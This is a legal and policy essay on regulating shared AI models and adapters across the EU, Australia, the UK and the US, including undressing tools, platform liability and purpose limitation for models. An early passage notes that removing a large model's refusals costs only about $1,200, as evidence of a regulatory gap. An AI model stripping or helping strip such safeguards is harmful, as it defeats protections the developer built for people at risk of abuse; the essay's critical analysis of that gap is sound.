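Few hobbyists will come near that limit. Suppose Kestrel took 3 × 10²³ calculations to train, so the limit is 10²³. A gaming graphics card that performs 50 trillion calculations a second would perform 3.6 × 10¹⁷ in two hours of training an adapter, about 1/280,000 of the limit. Merging and compressing models involve even less computing, or none that would count as training.

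Removing a large model's refusals also takes far less computation than the limit. Doing this for GLM-5.3 costs $1,200. If all of that went on chips rented at $2 an hour, each performing 400 trillion calculations a second, it would pay for about 9 × 10²⁰ calculations. The limit for an original model trained with 10²⁵ calculations would be almost 4,000 times higher.

The rule sensibly spares hobbyists from paperwork meant for large developers. But the amount of computing a modification uses is a poor measure of its danger, because one that uses little can remove the safeguards the original developer had to build. The person who removes them this way has no duties under this part of the AI Act. The original developer may have to consider such modifications when assessing a model that poses systemic risk, but can't undo them.

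### Three uploads under these rules

Suppose three people upload models to Hugging Face. The maker of Kestrel posts the model's weights. A hobbyist posts an adapter trained to undress people in photographs. A third person builds an image editor that runs on the site with no filter.

| Upload | Is it an AI system? | Is the uploader breaking the ban on intimate material? |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel's unmodified weights | Probably not, if posted without a program | Probably not |
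| Adapter made to undress people | Unsettled | Yes, if it is a system and he supplies it commercially |
| Unfiltered image editor | Yes | Probably, if she supplies it commercially |

Kestrel's maker has to publish a training summary and adopt a copyright policy. If it posts only the weights, the bans probably don't apply. If it includes a program that lets people use the model straight away, it needs adequate safeguards, and a filter that users can switch off is unlikely to be enough. Leaving nude photographs out of the training data would be a better safeguard, because it also works when people run the model at home. But someone can add the missing ability with an adapter, and it is unclear whether loading a ready-made adapter counts as a significant technical modification.

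Anyone who later reposts the same file is probably not its provider, because they didn't develop it. Hugging Face can host Kestrel until it learns that something about the model is illegal. A complaint that the model could produce nude pictures would probably not be enough to establish this, since a moderator would have to work through the legal questions above to know whether that made the upload illegal.

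The adapter's purpose is obvious, so if a regulator treats it as a system, it falls under the intended-purpose rule and the hobbyist can't defend it by adding a filter. If the regulator treats it as only a component, the bans apply instead to someone who combines it with a base model and offers the result as an app.

This uncertainty also weakens a victim's notice to the platform. Hugging Face could reply that it cannot tell whether the adapter is illegal without a detailed legal examination, so the notice does not end its immunity. It can still remove the file under its own content policy, as long as it names the rule and gives the hobbyist its reasons. If the adapter had been made to produce child sexual abuse material, national criminal law might already forbid it.

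The image editor is the clearest case. It has a model, a page and a button, so it is a system. The person who built it is its provider, even though someone else trained the model. Its intended purpose is harmless, but it undresses people in pictures on a plain request and has no safeguards. Its provider could probably make it lawful by filtering requests and finished pictures and responding to reports of abuse. A separate AI Act rule, which Jarovsky describes, also requires her to mark its output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form.

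A victim could send Hugging Face the app's address and describe how it responded to an ordinary request. A moderator could check this in a minute using an artificial photograph, and the illegality would be fairly clear. To keep its immunity, Hugging Face would then have to switch off the app quickly or make sure its owner fixed it.

If a court decided that Hugging Face itself supplies the apps it runs, the company could no longer wait for notices and would need adequate safeguards on every image editor before users could open it. It would also risk the fine of up to 7% of turnover. If the purchase goes through, that fine could be calculated on Nvidia's turnover.

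## What Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States require

It is unclear whether the EU's ban on undressing tools covers a file of model weights on its own. Australia has largely avoided that doubt with a legal category for model-sharing platforms, and the United Kingdom with a ban on supplying certain tools that is worded broadly enough to include a model file. In the United States, federal law mainly covers the images people make and leaves regulation of the models to the states.

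### Australia's rules for model distribution platforms

Australia's rules are in a binding standard from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services)* standard (2024) took effect on 22 December 2024 and applies to foreign services to the extent that Australians use them. It defines a "model distribution platform" as a service that lets users upload machine learning models and has "a purpose which includes making available machine learning models".

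The standard covers two classes of material. Class 1A is child sexual exploitation material, material that promotes terrorism, and the most extreme depictions of crime and violence. Class 1B is other depictions of crime and violence, and material about illegal drugs. Lack of consent alone does not put a sexual deepfake of an adult in either class, so the standard would do little about an adapter trained to generate images of an actress.

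A model distribution platform must:

- forbid users, in its terms, to generate, store or share material of either class through the service;
- require each uploader to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others use the model to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material;
- let people report problems, investigate their reports and tell them the outcome;
- run systems that "effectively deter" people from using the service to make, find or share child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, and that disrupt their attempts; and
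- remove such material as soon as practicable after learning of it, and close the accounts of repeat offenders.

If a platform learns that an Australian user has generated child sexual exploitation material with a model it hosts, it must also take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model, even if the uploader broke no rule. Read literally, this duty covers every popular image model, since somebody has probably misused each of them. What counts as appropriate depends partly on the level of risk and on the service's scale and reach. Deleting an adapter made to depict a real child would be proportionate, but deleting a general image model because one person misused it rarely would be.

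Model-sharing platforms are also exempt from some duties that other services have. They don't have to carry out a formal risk assessment or, unlike file-storage services, detect known images of child sexual abuse. Most importantly, platforms that let visitors run hosted models are exempt from the duties of companies that run their own image generators. Those companies must prevent their generators from producing child sexual exploitation material and test them regularly, unless the generators' safeguards already make the risk immaterial. This exemption is hard to justify, since hosted apps are the easiest part of the service to abuse and to control.

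### The dispute over GitHub

In May 2025 eSafety wrote to GitHub, saying that the site was a model distribution platform and was probably breaking the standard. The regulator cited Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model whose training data included child sexual abuse material and that people had used to make more such material. GitHub may have removed the original, but eSafety understood that the same model, or a nearly identical one, was still available there.

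GitHub replied that it was built for program code. It blocks files larger than 100 MiB (about 105 megabytes), and its separate service for larger files has limits of 2 to 5 GiB. It was therefore not meant for distributing models. GitHub offered a selection of models in its marketplace, but users could not add their own.

eSafety rejected this in June. Making models available need only be one purpose of the service, and the marketplace was enough to show that. Users could also upload models to the main site, in several pieces if necessary, and it didn't matter that the site was badly suited to this. eSafety added that supporting code and documentation could count too. GitHub still disagreed, and warned that it could not detect the misuse of models it did not run.

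GitHub's argument about size is reasonable for large models but weak for adapters. In the Kestrel example, the correction to one table of weights takes up 0.25 MiB, so an adapter that corrects 300 such tables is about 75 MiB, which GitHub would accept as an ordinary file. But eSafety's reading is also a problem if it counts code that merely loads a model from another site as a model, because the standard could then require thousands of programmers to assess risks they know nothing about.

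### What Hugging Face changed

In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. Australians had downloaded models from platforms like Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children and of survivors of abuse. The new terms give uploaders the duty that the standard requires, and Hugging Face must enforce that duty when it learns of a breach. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

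The regulator said the new duty applies to all account holders, but ConductAtlas describes the matching rule in Hugging Face's content policy as a duty on Australian users. A duty limited to Australian users would not cover uploaders in other countries, whose models Australians can also download.

The best evidence of what changed afterwards comes from AI Forensics, which found in July 2026, eight months later, that almost none of the image and video apps in its sample checked the pictures they produced. This suggests that few app builders had responded to the new terms by adding a filter, the most obvious "appropriate step" for an image editor. It does not prove that Hugging Face broke Australian law, since the researchers did not examine how it handled reports from Australia.

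eSafety had a clearer success with a British company that ran three of the most widely used undressing services. These received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia and advertised "schoolgirl" images. After an official warning in September 2025, the company blocked Australian users. The services did not have to close anywhere else, and a determined Australian could still get around the block by disguising their location. But even a weak barrier probably deters some casual users.

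### Britain's offences for making and supplying tools

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created two offences that matter for model sharing. It became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), but its parts took effect on different dates.

The first offence is making, possessing, supplying or offering to supply anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. This can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form". A file of weights or an adapter clearly fits this description. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. People have a defence if they prove they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was.

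Making abuse images with AI was already a crime in Britain, but owning a model fine-tuned to make them was not. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes an anonymous web page that linked to models of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. The factsheet says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise models to make abuse images. The wording of the offence mostly supports this. Kestrel's maker, for example, did not make or adapt its model to create abuse images, even if someone else later uses it that way.

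It is unclear whether this offence has started. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers set the start date, and in August the official text still marked the offence as not in force. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026), new offences covering certain pornographic images began on 6 November. Those offences cover finished images, so the ban on models may not have started with them.

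The second offence, in force since 29 June 2026, concerns fake intimate images of adults. It bans making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing for use as a generator of such images. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the "thing" would in practice be a technological tool or service. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that someone made or supplied it for that use. The maximum sentence is three years.

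The British offence solves two problems with the EU ban. It covers an undressing adapter even if nobody has combined it with a program, and it covers a hobbyist who shares the adapter for fun, because the supply need not be commercial. It also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad.

The British offence is weaker than the EU ban against general tools. An image editor that restores old photographs but also undresses people on request can break the EU ban because it lacks safeguards. In Britain, a court would first have to find that a reasonable person would think its maker supplied it for creating intimate images. Most people would probably not think that of an ordinary editor, at least until its owner learned how often users abused it and did nothing. If a tool meets the test, its supplier can still avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent its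 use without the consent of the person shown.

It is also unclear how the reasonable-person test applies to the actress adapter. An ordinary observer might take it for fan art if its page shows her only in evening dress, but might decide differently if the uploader had stored the file among 50 pornographic ones. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) offers guidance to police, but it isn't binding and appeared in mid-October, more than three months after the offence took effect.

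Both offences protect platforms that store a user's file without knowing what it is. Once a platform knows, it must promptly remove the file or disable access to it. Disabling access appears to let the platform keep a locked copy while the uploader appeals. But the protection covers "storing" information, and Hugging Face does more than that when it runs an undressing app on its own computers. A prosecutor could argue that Hugging Face helps supply the service, though the company would answer that the app's owner controls what the app does.

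### Permission to test models for abuse images

According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the British government announced in November 2025 that technology companies and child-safety charities would be able to test models for child sexual abuse material before release without breaking the law against making it. Some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

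The Act lets a minister authorise testers and give them a defence to listed offences, including making abuse images and possessing a model built to create them. The testers may investigate whether somebody built a model to create such images or whether an ordinary model can produce them. The minister can impose conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission.

This power has existed since 29 June, but it protects nobody until the minister has issued regulations and authorised a particular tester. It also doesn't require anyone to test, so a developer that suspects its model would fail can choose not to ask for a test. The arrangement could still help a platform that has a suspicious adapter but no lawful way to check what images it generates, since an authorised charity could run the adapter and report the result.

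### The Online Safety Act and Civitai's departure

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services where users can encounter content uploaded by other users, including foreign services with a significant number of British users. It defines content to include "data of any description", so a model file can qualify. Platforms must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content they learn about. Sites that allow pornography must also check that visitors are adults. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

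In July 2025 Civitai blocked British users just before the age-check rules took effect. The company said its small team could not manage the risk assessments, age checks and legal liability. This is plausible, since most of the pictures on the site were not safe for work and age checks cost money. The block mainly cut off British hobbyists, along with children who might have seen pornography there. It did little for British victims of sexual deepfakes, because Civitai had already removed its models of real people in May, people elsewhere could still use the site, and copies of the deleted models remained on Hugging Face.

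Since 29 June 2026 the Online Safety Act has also required platforms to take down a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a report from the person shown or someone acting for them. Platforms must also take down any other content they identify as the same or substantially the same. This duty covers only copies the platform has identified, so MLex overstates it by describing it as a duty to prevent re-uploads. Because the 48-hour rule applies to images, the person shown can use it against the sample pictures on an adapter's page but needs a different rule to have the adapter removed.

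It is less clear whether the law covers a picture that a hosted app makes for one visitor, because no other user has shared it. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties to "AI services", meaning internet services that can generate content in whole or in part. Hugging Face's hosted apps could bring it within that definition, even though most of the site only stores files. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have proposed regulations by then.

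Ofcom is also working on stricter rules within its existing powers. In November, it proposed that platforms do more to combat child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

### American immunity for what users upload

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A woman whose face appears in a stranger's adapter can sue the stranger. If she sues Hugging Face for hosting the file, the company will reply that the adapter is information provided by another person. This argument is strong because the statute doesn't limit "information" to words and pictures, and deciding whether to keep a user's file online is a typical publisher's decision.

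The argument is weaker for hosted apps. The immunity doesn't cover information that the service helped to create or develop, even in part. When someone uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate, Hugging Face's computers generate the picture. In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a housing website, a federal appeals court held that a service loses its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful, but keeps it if it only supplies neutral tools. Hugging Face could call its processors neutral, since they run whatever code the app's owner uploads. A victim could answer that the picture would not exist without them. The higher courts do not appear to have settled this question for AI models.

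Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal law. American platforms must also report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, though they don't have to search for it. Section 230 doesn't block intellectual property claims either, which is why platforms have a separate procedure for copyright complaints.

That second exception could matter to celebrities. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. In 2021 the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and its neighbours treated that right as intellectual property and let a television presenter sue Facebook over an advertisement that used her photograph. The appeals court for California and other western states had earlier limited the exception to federal intellectual property law. A celebrity might therefore be able to sue a platform in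 Pennsylvania but not in California. They would still have to show that the platform used their likeness in a way the state forbids. A private person might find it hard to show that their likeness has commercial value.

### The Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties.

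It applies to services that mainly provide a forum for what users create, which probably includes Hugging Face and Civitai. A victim could demand that they remove a sexual picture of herself from a model's page, a comment or a dataset.

She probably could not use the Act to remove the model. It covers an "intimate visual depiction", which depends on an older definition that includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". That definition more naturally describes an image file, which always converts into the same picture. An adapter can produce millions of pictures, including harmless ones, and contains no particular intimate image until someone writes a request. A lawyer could still argue that an adapter fits the definition, and Gorwa and Veale's comparison of a model to a compressed file supports that argument, but a court would have to read the Act very broadly to accept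 it.

The 48-hour rule also comes too late for some victims. A student may make a picture of a classmate on Monday and send it to the rest of the class that evening. By the time a platform removes the posted copy on Wednesday, everyone the victim knows may have seen it.

### State laws on undressing tools

Some states have gone further than Congress by regulating the people who supply the tools. Their laws differ in how closely a tool must be tied to abuse.

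| State | What the law covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Developing or distributing an AI system to make child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes | This must be the person's sole intent |
| Tennessee | Knowingly making, possessing or distributing software for AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Somebody must have designed it specifically for that |
| California | Making or sharing sexual deepfakes, and knowingly or recklessly helping others to do so | Mainly gives victims and public lawyers the right to sue |

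The Texas law would cover a hobbyist who posts an adapter made only to undress people without their consent. The hobbyist could try to avoid it by adding a second, harmless function. California's law is the most relevant to platforms, because it can make companies liable if they keep providing services to a deepfake pornography business after receiving evidence of what it does. In 2024, without such a law, San Francisco's city attorney used rules on unfair business practices to sue the operators of 16 undressing websites, and several of the sites went offline.

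Section 230 limits what states can do because it overrides conflicting state laws, including criminal ones. A state can prosecute the person who made the adapter, but if it tries to punish a platform for hosting the file, the platform can claim immunity. California's lawyers would probably reply that they are punishing the platform for its own decision to keep helping a known abuser, but many decisions to leave content online can be described that way. President Trump added another obstacle in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers unlawful or harmful to national policy. He also wants a federal law to replace those state laws. He asked that it leave state child-safety rules in place, but that exception might not protect a state law about deepfakes of adults.

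### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US constitution limits laws that restrict speech, and courts have extended it to computer code. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that source code deserves protection because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Opponents of restrictions on open models argue that model weights are also code, so a law against publishing them would restrict speech.

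The comparison between source code and weights is imperfect, because a programmer can learn how source code works by reading it, while almost nobody can learn anything by reading 12 billion weights. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and scientific communication has strong protection even when few people can follow it.

Even if courts treated weights as speech, the government might still be able to restrict them. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. Under that approach, the government needs an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it may not restrict much more speech than that purpose requires. A ban on adapters made to create fake nude images of people without their consent would have a good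 chance of being upheld. A ban on all image models that someone could misuse would be much harder to defend, because it would stop a lot of lawful publishing.

The US Constitution may limit laws against models that make child sexual abuse material. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images of children that involved no real child and were not obscene. States can still ban obscene images, and their case against a model is strongest when someone trained it on photographs of abuse or made it to depict a real child. A law that covers every model able to generate sexual images of invented children might be unconstitutional.

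### Federal restrictions on open-weight and Chinese models

American restrictions on Chinese models have mostly concerned government use. The defence law for the 2026 fiscal year required the Pentagon to stop using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and several states have banned its app from official devices. A Senate bill from January 2025 would have prohibited all imports of Chinese AI technology, which could have made it illegal for an American hobbyist to download a Chinese model such as Qwen. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, by contrast, encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models.

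The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Nvidia's filing on the purchase warned investors that some groups were lobbying for stricter controls on open-source software, and that new restrictions on distributing or using foreign models could hurt the business. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that restrictions are coming. It is better evidence that no general federal ban on hosting foreign models was in force in September 2026, because Nvidia would have had to describe one as a present problem.

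A ban on Chinese models would also do little about most of the abuse described so far. Undressing apps can run on American or European models, and so can someone's adapted model for drawing a classmate. The ban would affect cyberattacks more, because GLM-5.3 is Chinese, but attackers could still download that model from ModelScope.

### Who must act, and when

The three countries put the first duty on different people.

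| Country | Before any complaint | After a complaint or other warning |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Uploaders reduce the risk of child exploitation and terrorist material; platforms set terms and run systems to deter it | Platforms remove the material and take appropriate action on the model |
| United Kingdom | People may not make or supply undressing tools; platforms assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Platforms promptly remove banned tools, and remove reported intimate images within 48 hours |
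| United States | Some states ban the making or supply of certain tools; platforms provide a way to report intimate images | Platforms remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, with no equivalent federal duty for models |

If a man in Manchester uploads an adapter made to undress women in photographs, with a description that makes its purpose plain, he commits a crime in Britain as soon as he offers the file, even if nobody downloads it. Hugging Face does not commit that crime while it doesn't know about the file. But a single clear report from a British user would give it that knowledge, and it would then have to remove the adapter promptly or risk prosecution.

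If a boy in Sydney uses the adapter on a photograph of a 15-year-old classmate, the Australian standard also applies. Hugging Face should already have required the uploader to reduce this risk, and once it learns what the boy did, it must act on both the adapter and any picture stored on the site. If his victim is an adult teacher, the standard protects her much less.

Under the Take It Down Act, a woman in Ohio who finds a fake nude picture of herself on Hugging Face can have it removed within 48 hours. The Act does not require the platform to remove the adapter that produced the picture, so the adapter can be used to make more. To get the adapter removed, she has to rely on Hugging Face's own content policy or on the British report.

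An unfiltered image editor with an innocent description is harder to deal with in all three countries. Britain's ban probably doesn't cover it, the US Take It Down Act applies only to published pictures, and Australia exempts platforms from the duty to prevent harmful results from the apps they host. Australia's general duty to deter and disrupt abuse comes closest to requiring a filter in advance, but only to protect children. For adults, only the EU's new ban clearly requires the editor's supplier to add safeguards before a victim complains.

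## Limiting a model to the purpose it was trained for

The laws against undressing tools would not stop an insurer from using a hospital's tumour-detection model to set premiums. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, proposes a law against this kind of repurposing. The article first circulated in January 2024 and appeared in a law journal in 2025.

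### What the rule would require

Purpose limitation is already a principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. An organisation must state a specific purpose by the time it collects someone's data, and it may not later use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. But the GDPR covers only information about identifiable people, so it doesn't apply to a trained model that counts as anonymous, as some may.

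Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would close this gap with one rule for models and one for datasets. People could train, use and share a model only for the purposes for which its training data was originally collected. Anyone who trained a model on a dataset would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them, even if somebody had since anonymized the dataset.

The developer would state the model's purpose before training, and that purpose would bind everyone who later used, altered or republished the model. A use-restricted licence has the same aim, but it relies on copyright or contract, and it is doubtful that either can be enforced once the weights have been passed on several times. A statute would bind even people who had never accepted any terms.

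The developer would also have to assess how others could misuse the model, including for purposes the developer does not intend. If the AI Act classes any of these uses as high-risk, as it does the screening of job applicants, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register. Anyone who wanted to publish a registered model's weights would need a regulator's permission. The regulator could instead require "hosted access", where the developer keeps the weights and lets approved users send requests to the model.

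### The argument from power

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main example is a model that estimates from a voice recording whether the speaker is depressed. Psychiatric patients volunteer their recordings and medical records, and the model learns which speech patterns go with which diagnosis. Whoever holds the model can then estimate the diagnosis of anyone whose voice they can record, so the patients' decision to take part affects the privacy of everyone outside the research.

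Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the ability to derive such information about almost anybody a form of "informational power". In their view, a company gains this power when it obtains the model, before it applies it to anyone. They therefore want the law to regulate who may hold a model and for what purpose, as well as each use of it. In an earlier paper, summarised in Mühlhoff's *New preprint*, they borrow this preventive approach from the law on controlling risks, under which a government can justify more restriction before any harm occurs if the potential damage is greater.

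They also doubt that victims can get redress. A rejected applicant rarely learns that software estimated her mental health. If she finds out, she has to prove it, and the loss from one rejected application may be too small to justify a lawsuit. Many applicants will consent to such an assessment because the employer won't consider them otherwise. The misuse may also begin years after the research, when another company has bought the model's developer.

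Another argument is that volunteers might stop giving data to medical research if insurers and employers end up with the results. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite a 2023 report in The Observer that UK Biobank, which collects health data from volunteers, had shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

The argument from power is a good reason to act early, but it supports only part of the proposal. A rule about purposes leaves the model, and therefore the power, with everyone who has a copy. Hosted access fits the argument better because it limits who holds the weights. The rule also lets anyone gain the same power for a bad purpose by declaring that purpose from the start. An insurer could tell its customers that it records their calls to estimate their health, train a model on the recordings, and comply with purpose limitation. To prevent that, lawmakers would also have to prohibit some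 purposes.

### From depression research to a job interview

Suppose a university hospital trains a depression model on volunteers' recordings and publishes the weights on a platform. A software company downloads the model and builds it into a tool for assessing video interviews, and an employer buys the tool. The example is realistic, since heise online's *AI models*, an interview with two researchers, mentions a company that offers software for recognising depressed job applicants by their voices.

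| Step | Data protection law | AI Act | The proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records volunteers and trains the model | State the research purpose and have a legal basis, such as explicit consent | No duties while the model serves only research | State the model's purpose, assess possible misuse, register the model |
| Hospital publishes the weights | No duties if the model is anonymous | No recruitment duties, since the hospital intends a medical use | Get permission, publish the purpose and the risk assessment |
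| Company builds the hiring tool | No duties for the model itself if it is anonymous | Forbidden if the tool infers emotions, otherwise the duties for high-risk systems | Forbidden |
| Employer assesses applicants | All the rules on health data | The same ban, or duties to supervise the tool and inform applicants | Forbidden |

The employer's use is already hard to defend legally. An estimate that a named applicant is depressed is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data. The employer would probably rely on the applicant's explicit consent, but European regulators consider consent in hiring unlikely to be freely given. Rejecting someone because of depression can also be illegal discrimination.

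The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines apply the ban to recruitment too, and treat a system for detecting depression at work as forbidden. The software company could try to avoid the ban by selling a "reliability score" instead. As Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out about insurers, a predicted illness can affect a larger calculation without appearing in the result.

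If the tool isn't banned, it is still a high-risk system because it assesses job applicants. The company would have to test and document it, enter it in an EU database and make sure people can supervise it. The 2026 amendments postponed the start of these duties to December 2027. The company would also have to record the original purpose of any personal data used in training, but that purpose would not have to match the new one. In the heise interview, Mühlhoff adds that private companies don't have to assess the effect of such a tool on fundamental rights.

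Before the AI Act was finalized, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier feared that its exemption for open-source models would let risky ones escape regulation. The final exemption does not cover high-risk systems, so the company could not avoid its duties by publishing the tool. But their broader complaint still holds, because the Act does not treat giving a model to someone with a different purpose as a risk in itself.

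The proposal would therefore add little to the law on the employer's final decision and would mainly affect what happens before it. The hospital would have to consider the model's possible use in hiring software before publishing it, and the software company would break the law by building the tool, so a regulator could act before any applicant had to complain.

The new use is also risky because a larger share of the people the model flags may not be depressed. Suppose the model detects 80% of people with depression and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. If half of a clinic's 1,000 patients are depressed, it flags 500 people, 400 of them correctly. If 50 of an employer's 1,000 applicants are depressed, it flags 230, only 40 of them correctly. The employer might then turn away 190 people because of an illness they don't have, even though the model's error rates are the same as in the clinic.

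### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting that data from the weights, or obtaining it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Containing only weights does not automatically make a model anonymous. Regulators decide case by case and have to consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

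Some models can't pass this test because their makers designed them to reproduce a person. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to imitate their voice. An adapter that draws a named actress similarly reproduces her face, so it probably contains personal data too. That would give her rights under the GDPR against whoever publishes it.

The depression model is different because it produces only a score, but it could still reveal something about the volunteers. Models are often more confident about examples they saw in training than about new ones. Someone who had a colleague's recording might use this difference to guess that the colleague was one of the patients. The hospital can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single person's data has much effect on the weights.

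If the hospital does this well enough, the model is anonymous and the GDPR no longer limits its purpose. Protecting the volunteers' privacy this well therefore removes the legal protection against misuse of the model. *Purpose First* (2025), a policy paper on data sharing, makes the related argument that European policy relies too heavily on privacy technology.

The EDPB's Opinion also covers models whose developers broke data protection law during training. If such a model still contains personal data, a company that wants to use it should first check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If the model is anonymous, the earlier breach does not affect the lawfulness of later use, so a regulator could fine the developer for the training while another company continued to use the model. The Opinion does not analyse when a new purpose is compatible with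 the old one, which is the main issue in the depression example.

The EU's Court of Justice later held, in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), that data without names can be personal when one organisation holds it and anonymous when another does, according to *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026). The case was about written comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy, not about AI. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still a draft when published in July, apply the ruling to a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. If the institute decides for itself how to use the extracts, whether it holds personal data depends on whether the institute itself can identify the patients.

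By the same reasoning, a depression model sold privately to a software company could be anonymous for that company even if the hospital could still connect it to patients. Publishing the model on a platform makes anonymity harder to claim, because under the draft guidelines, data meant for anyone to use is assessed from the perspective of those who will have access. On Hugging Face, that includes researchers who specialise in extracting training data. A published model may therefore stay under the GDPR even if the same file would fall outside it when sold privately.

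The ruling helps volunteers in one way, by requiring an organisation that collects their data to tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient won't be able to identify anyone. But when the hospital collects the data, it can't name a company that will find the model on a platform three years later.

### The precedent in European health data

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, comes closest to the proposal. It will let researchers apply to use health records for purposes such as health research, training algorithms and education. It prohibits uses such as advertising and decisions about job offers, insurance and credit. Most of these rules start in March 2029.

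Researchers will need a permit from a public body, will work on the records in a secure computer system, and can take only anonymous results out of it. This makes the purpose much easier to enforce than on a model-sharing platform, because the public body knows who has access and can withdraw that access. The regulation would cover the hospital's recordings only if the researchers had obtained them through this system.

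The protection weakens once anonymous results leave the system. Ruschemeier told heise that it is unclear how anyone would control their further use, because passing them to somebody else is not in itself a prohibited use. The results could include a trained model. If the model's first user is barred from screening applicants with it but can give it to a company that never sought a permit, the prohibition may not apply to that company.

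Patients can object to the use of their records, with some exceptions, but this protects them less than it appears to. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients object, researchers can train a depression model on the other 9,000, and it will probably work almost as well on the voices of those who objected. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore think individual consent and objection are the wrong tools for a danger that affects everybody.

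### What a platform would have to record and check

To apply the proposal, a platform would need more information than model cards now ask for, and it could verify only some of it.

| Information on the page | What the platform could check | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Why the original collector gathered the data | Whether the uploader filled in the field | Whether the people concerned agreed to that purpose |
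| The model's purpose | Whether it is the same as the parent model's | Whether a differently worded purpose is compatible |
| Parent models and datasets | Whether the weights resemble those of a known model | Whether the uploader used other data |
| Registration number | Whether the public register lists this model | Whether the developer assessed the risks honestly |

A derivative may be used only for purposes allowed for both its parent (P) and any new training data (D), which is the overlap P ∩ D. Suppose the parent may be used for depression research and diagnosis, and the new recordings for diagnosing depression and anxiety. The derivative may then be used only to diagnose depression. The set of allowed purposes can shrink with every generation but never grow. A merge of the depression model with one that recommends music might have no lawful use.

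Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier leave open whether a new purpose must be identical to the original one or only compatible with it. A compatibility test allows reuse that an identity requirement would block, but it lets purposes drift. One developer might turn the depression model into an app that supports patients, another might adapt the app for a company's wellbeing programme, and a third might use the programme to identify unreliable staff. Each new purpose can look close to the previous one. The platform would therefore have to keep the original purpose on every model page and compare each new purpose with the original.

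Uploaders often don't name the training data, so the platform would also have to decide how to treat models that lack this information. Forbidding all such models would close much of the platform, while allowing their unrestricted use would reward uploaders for leaving the information out. A workable compromise would be to require the information only for new models trained on data about patients, pupils, employees or similar groups.

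### The objections

The proposal suits a depression model much better than a general language model, which can translate a letter, write a program or summarise a medical record. Developers train general models on millions of web pages, mostly written by people who were sharing recipes or reviewing hotels with no thought of AI. Under a strict reading of the proposal, nobody could train a general model on this material.

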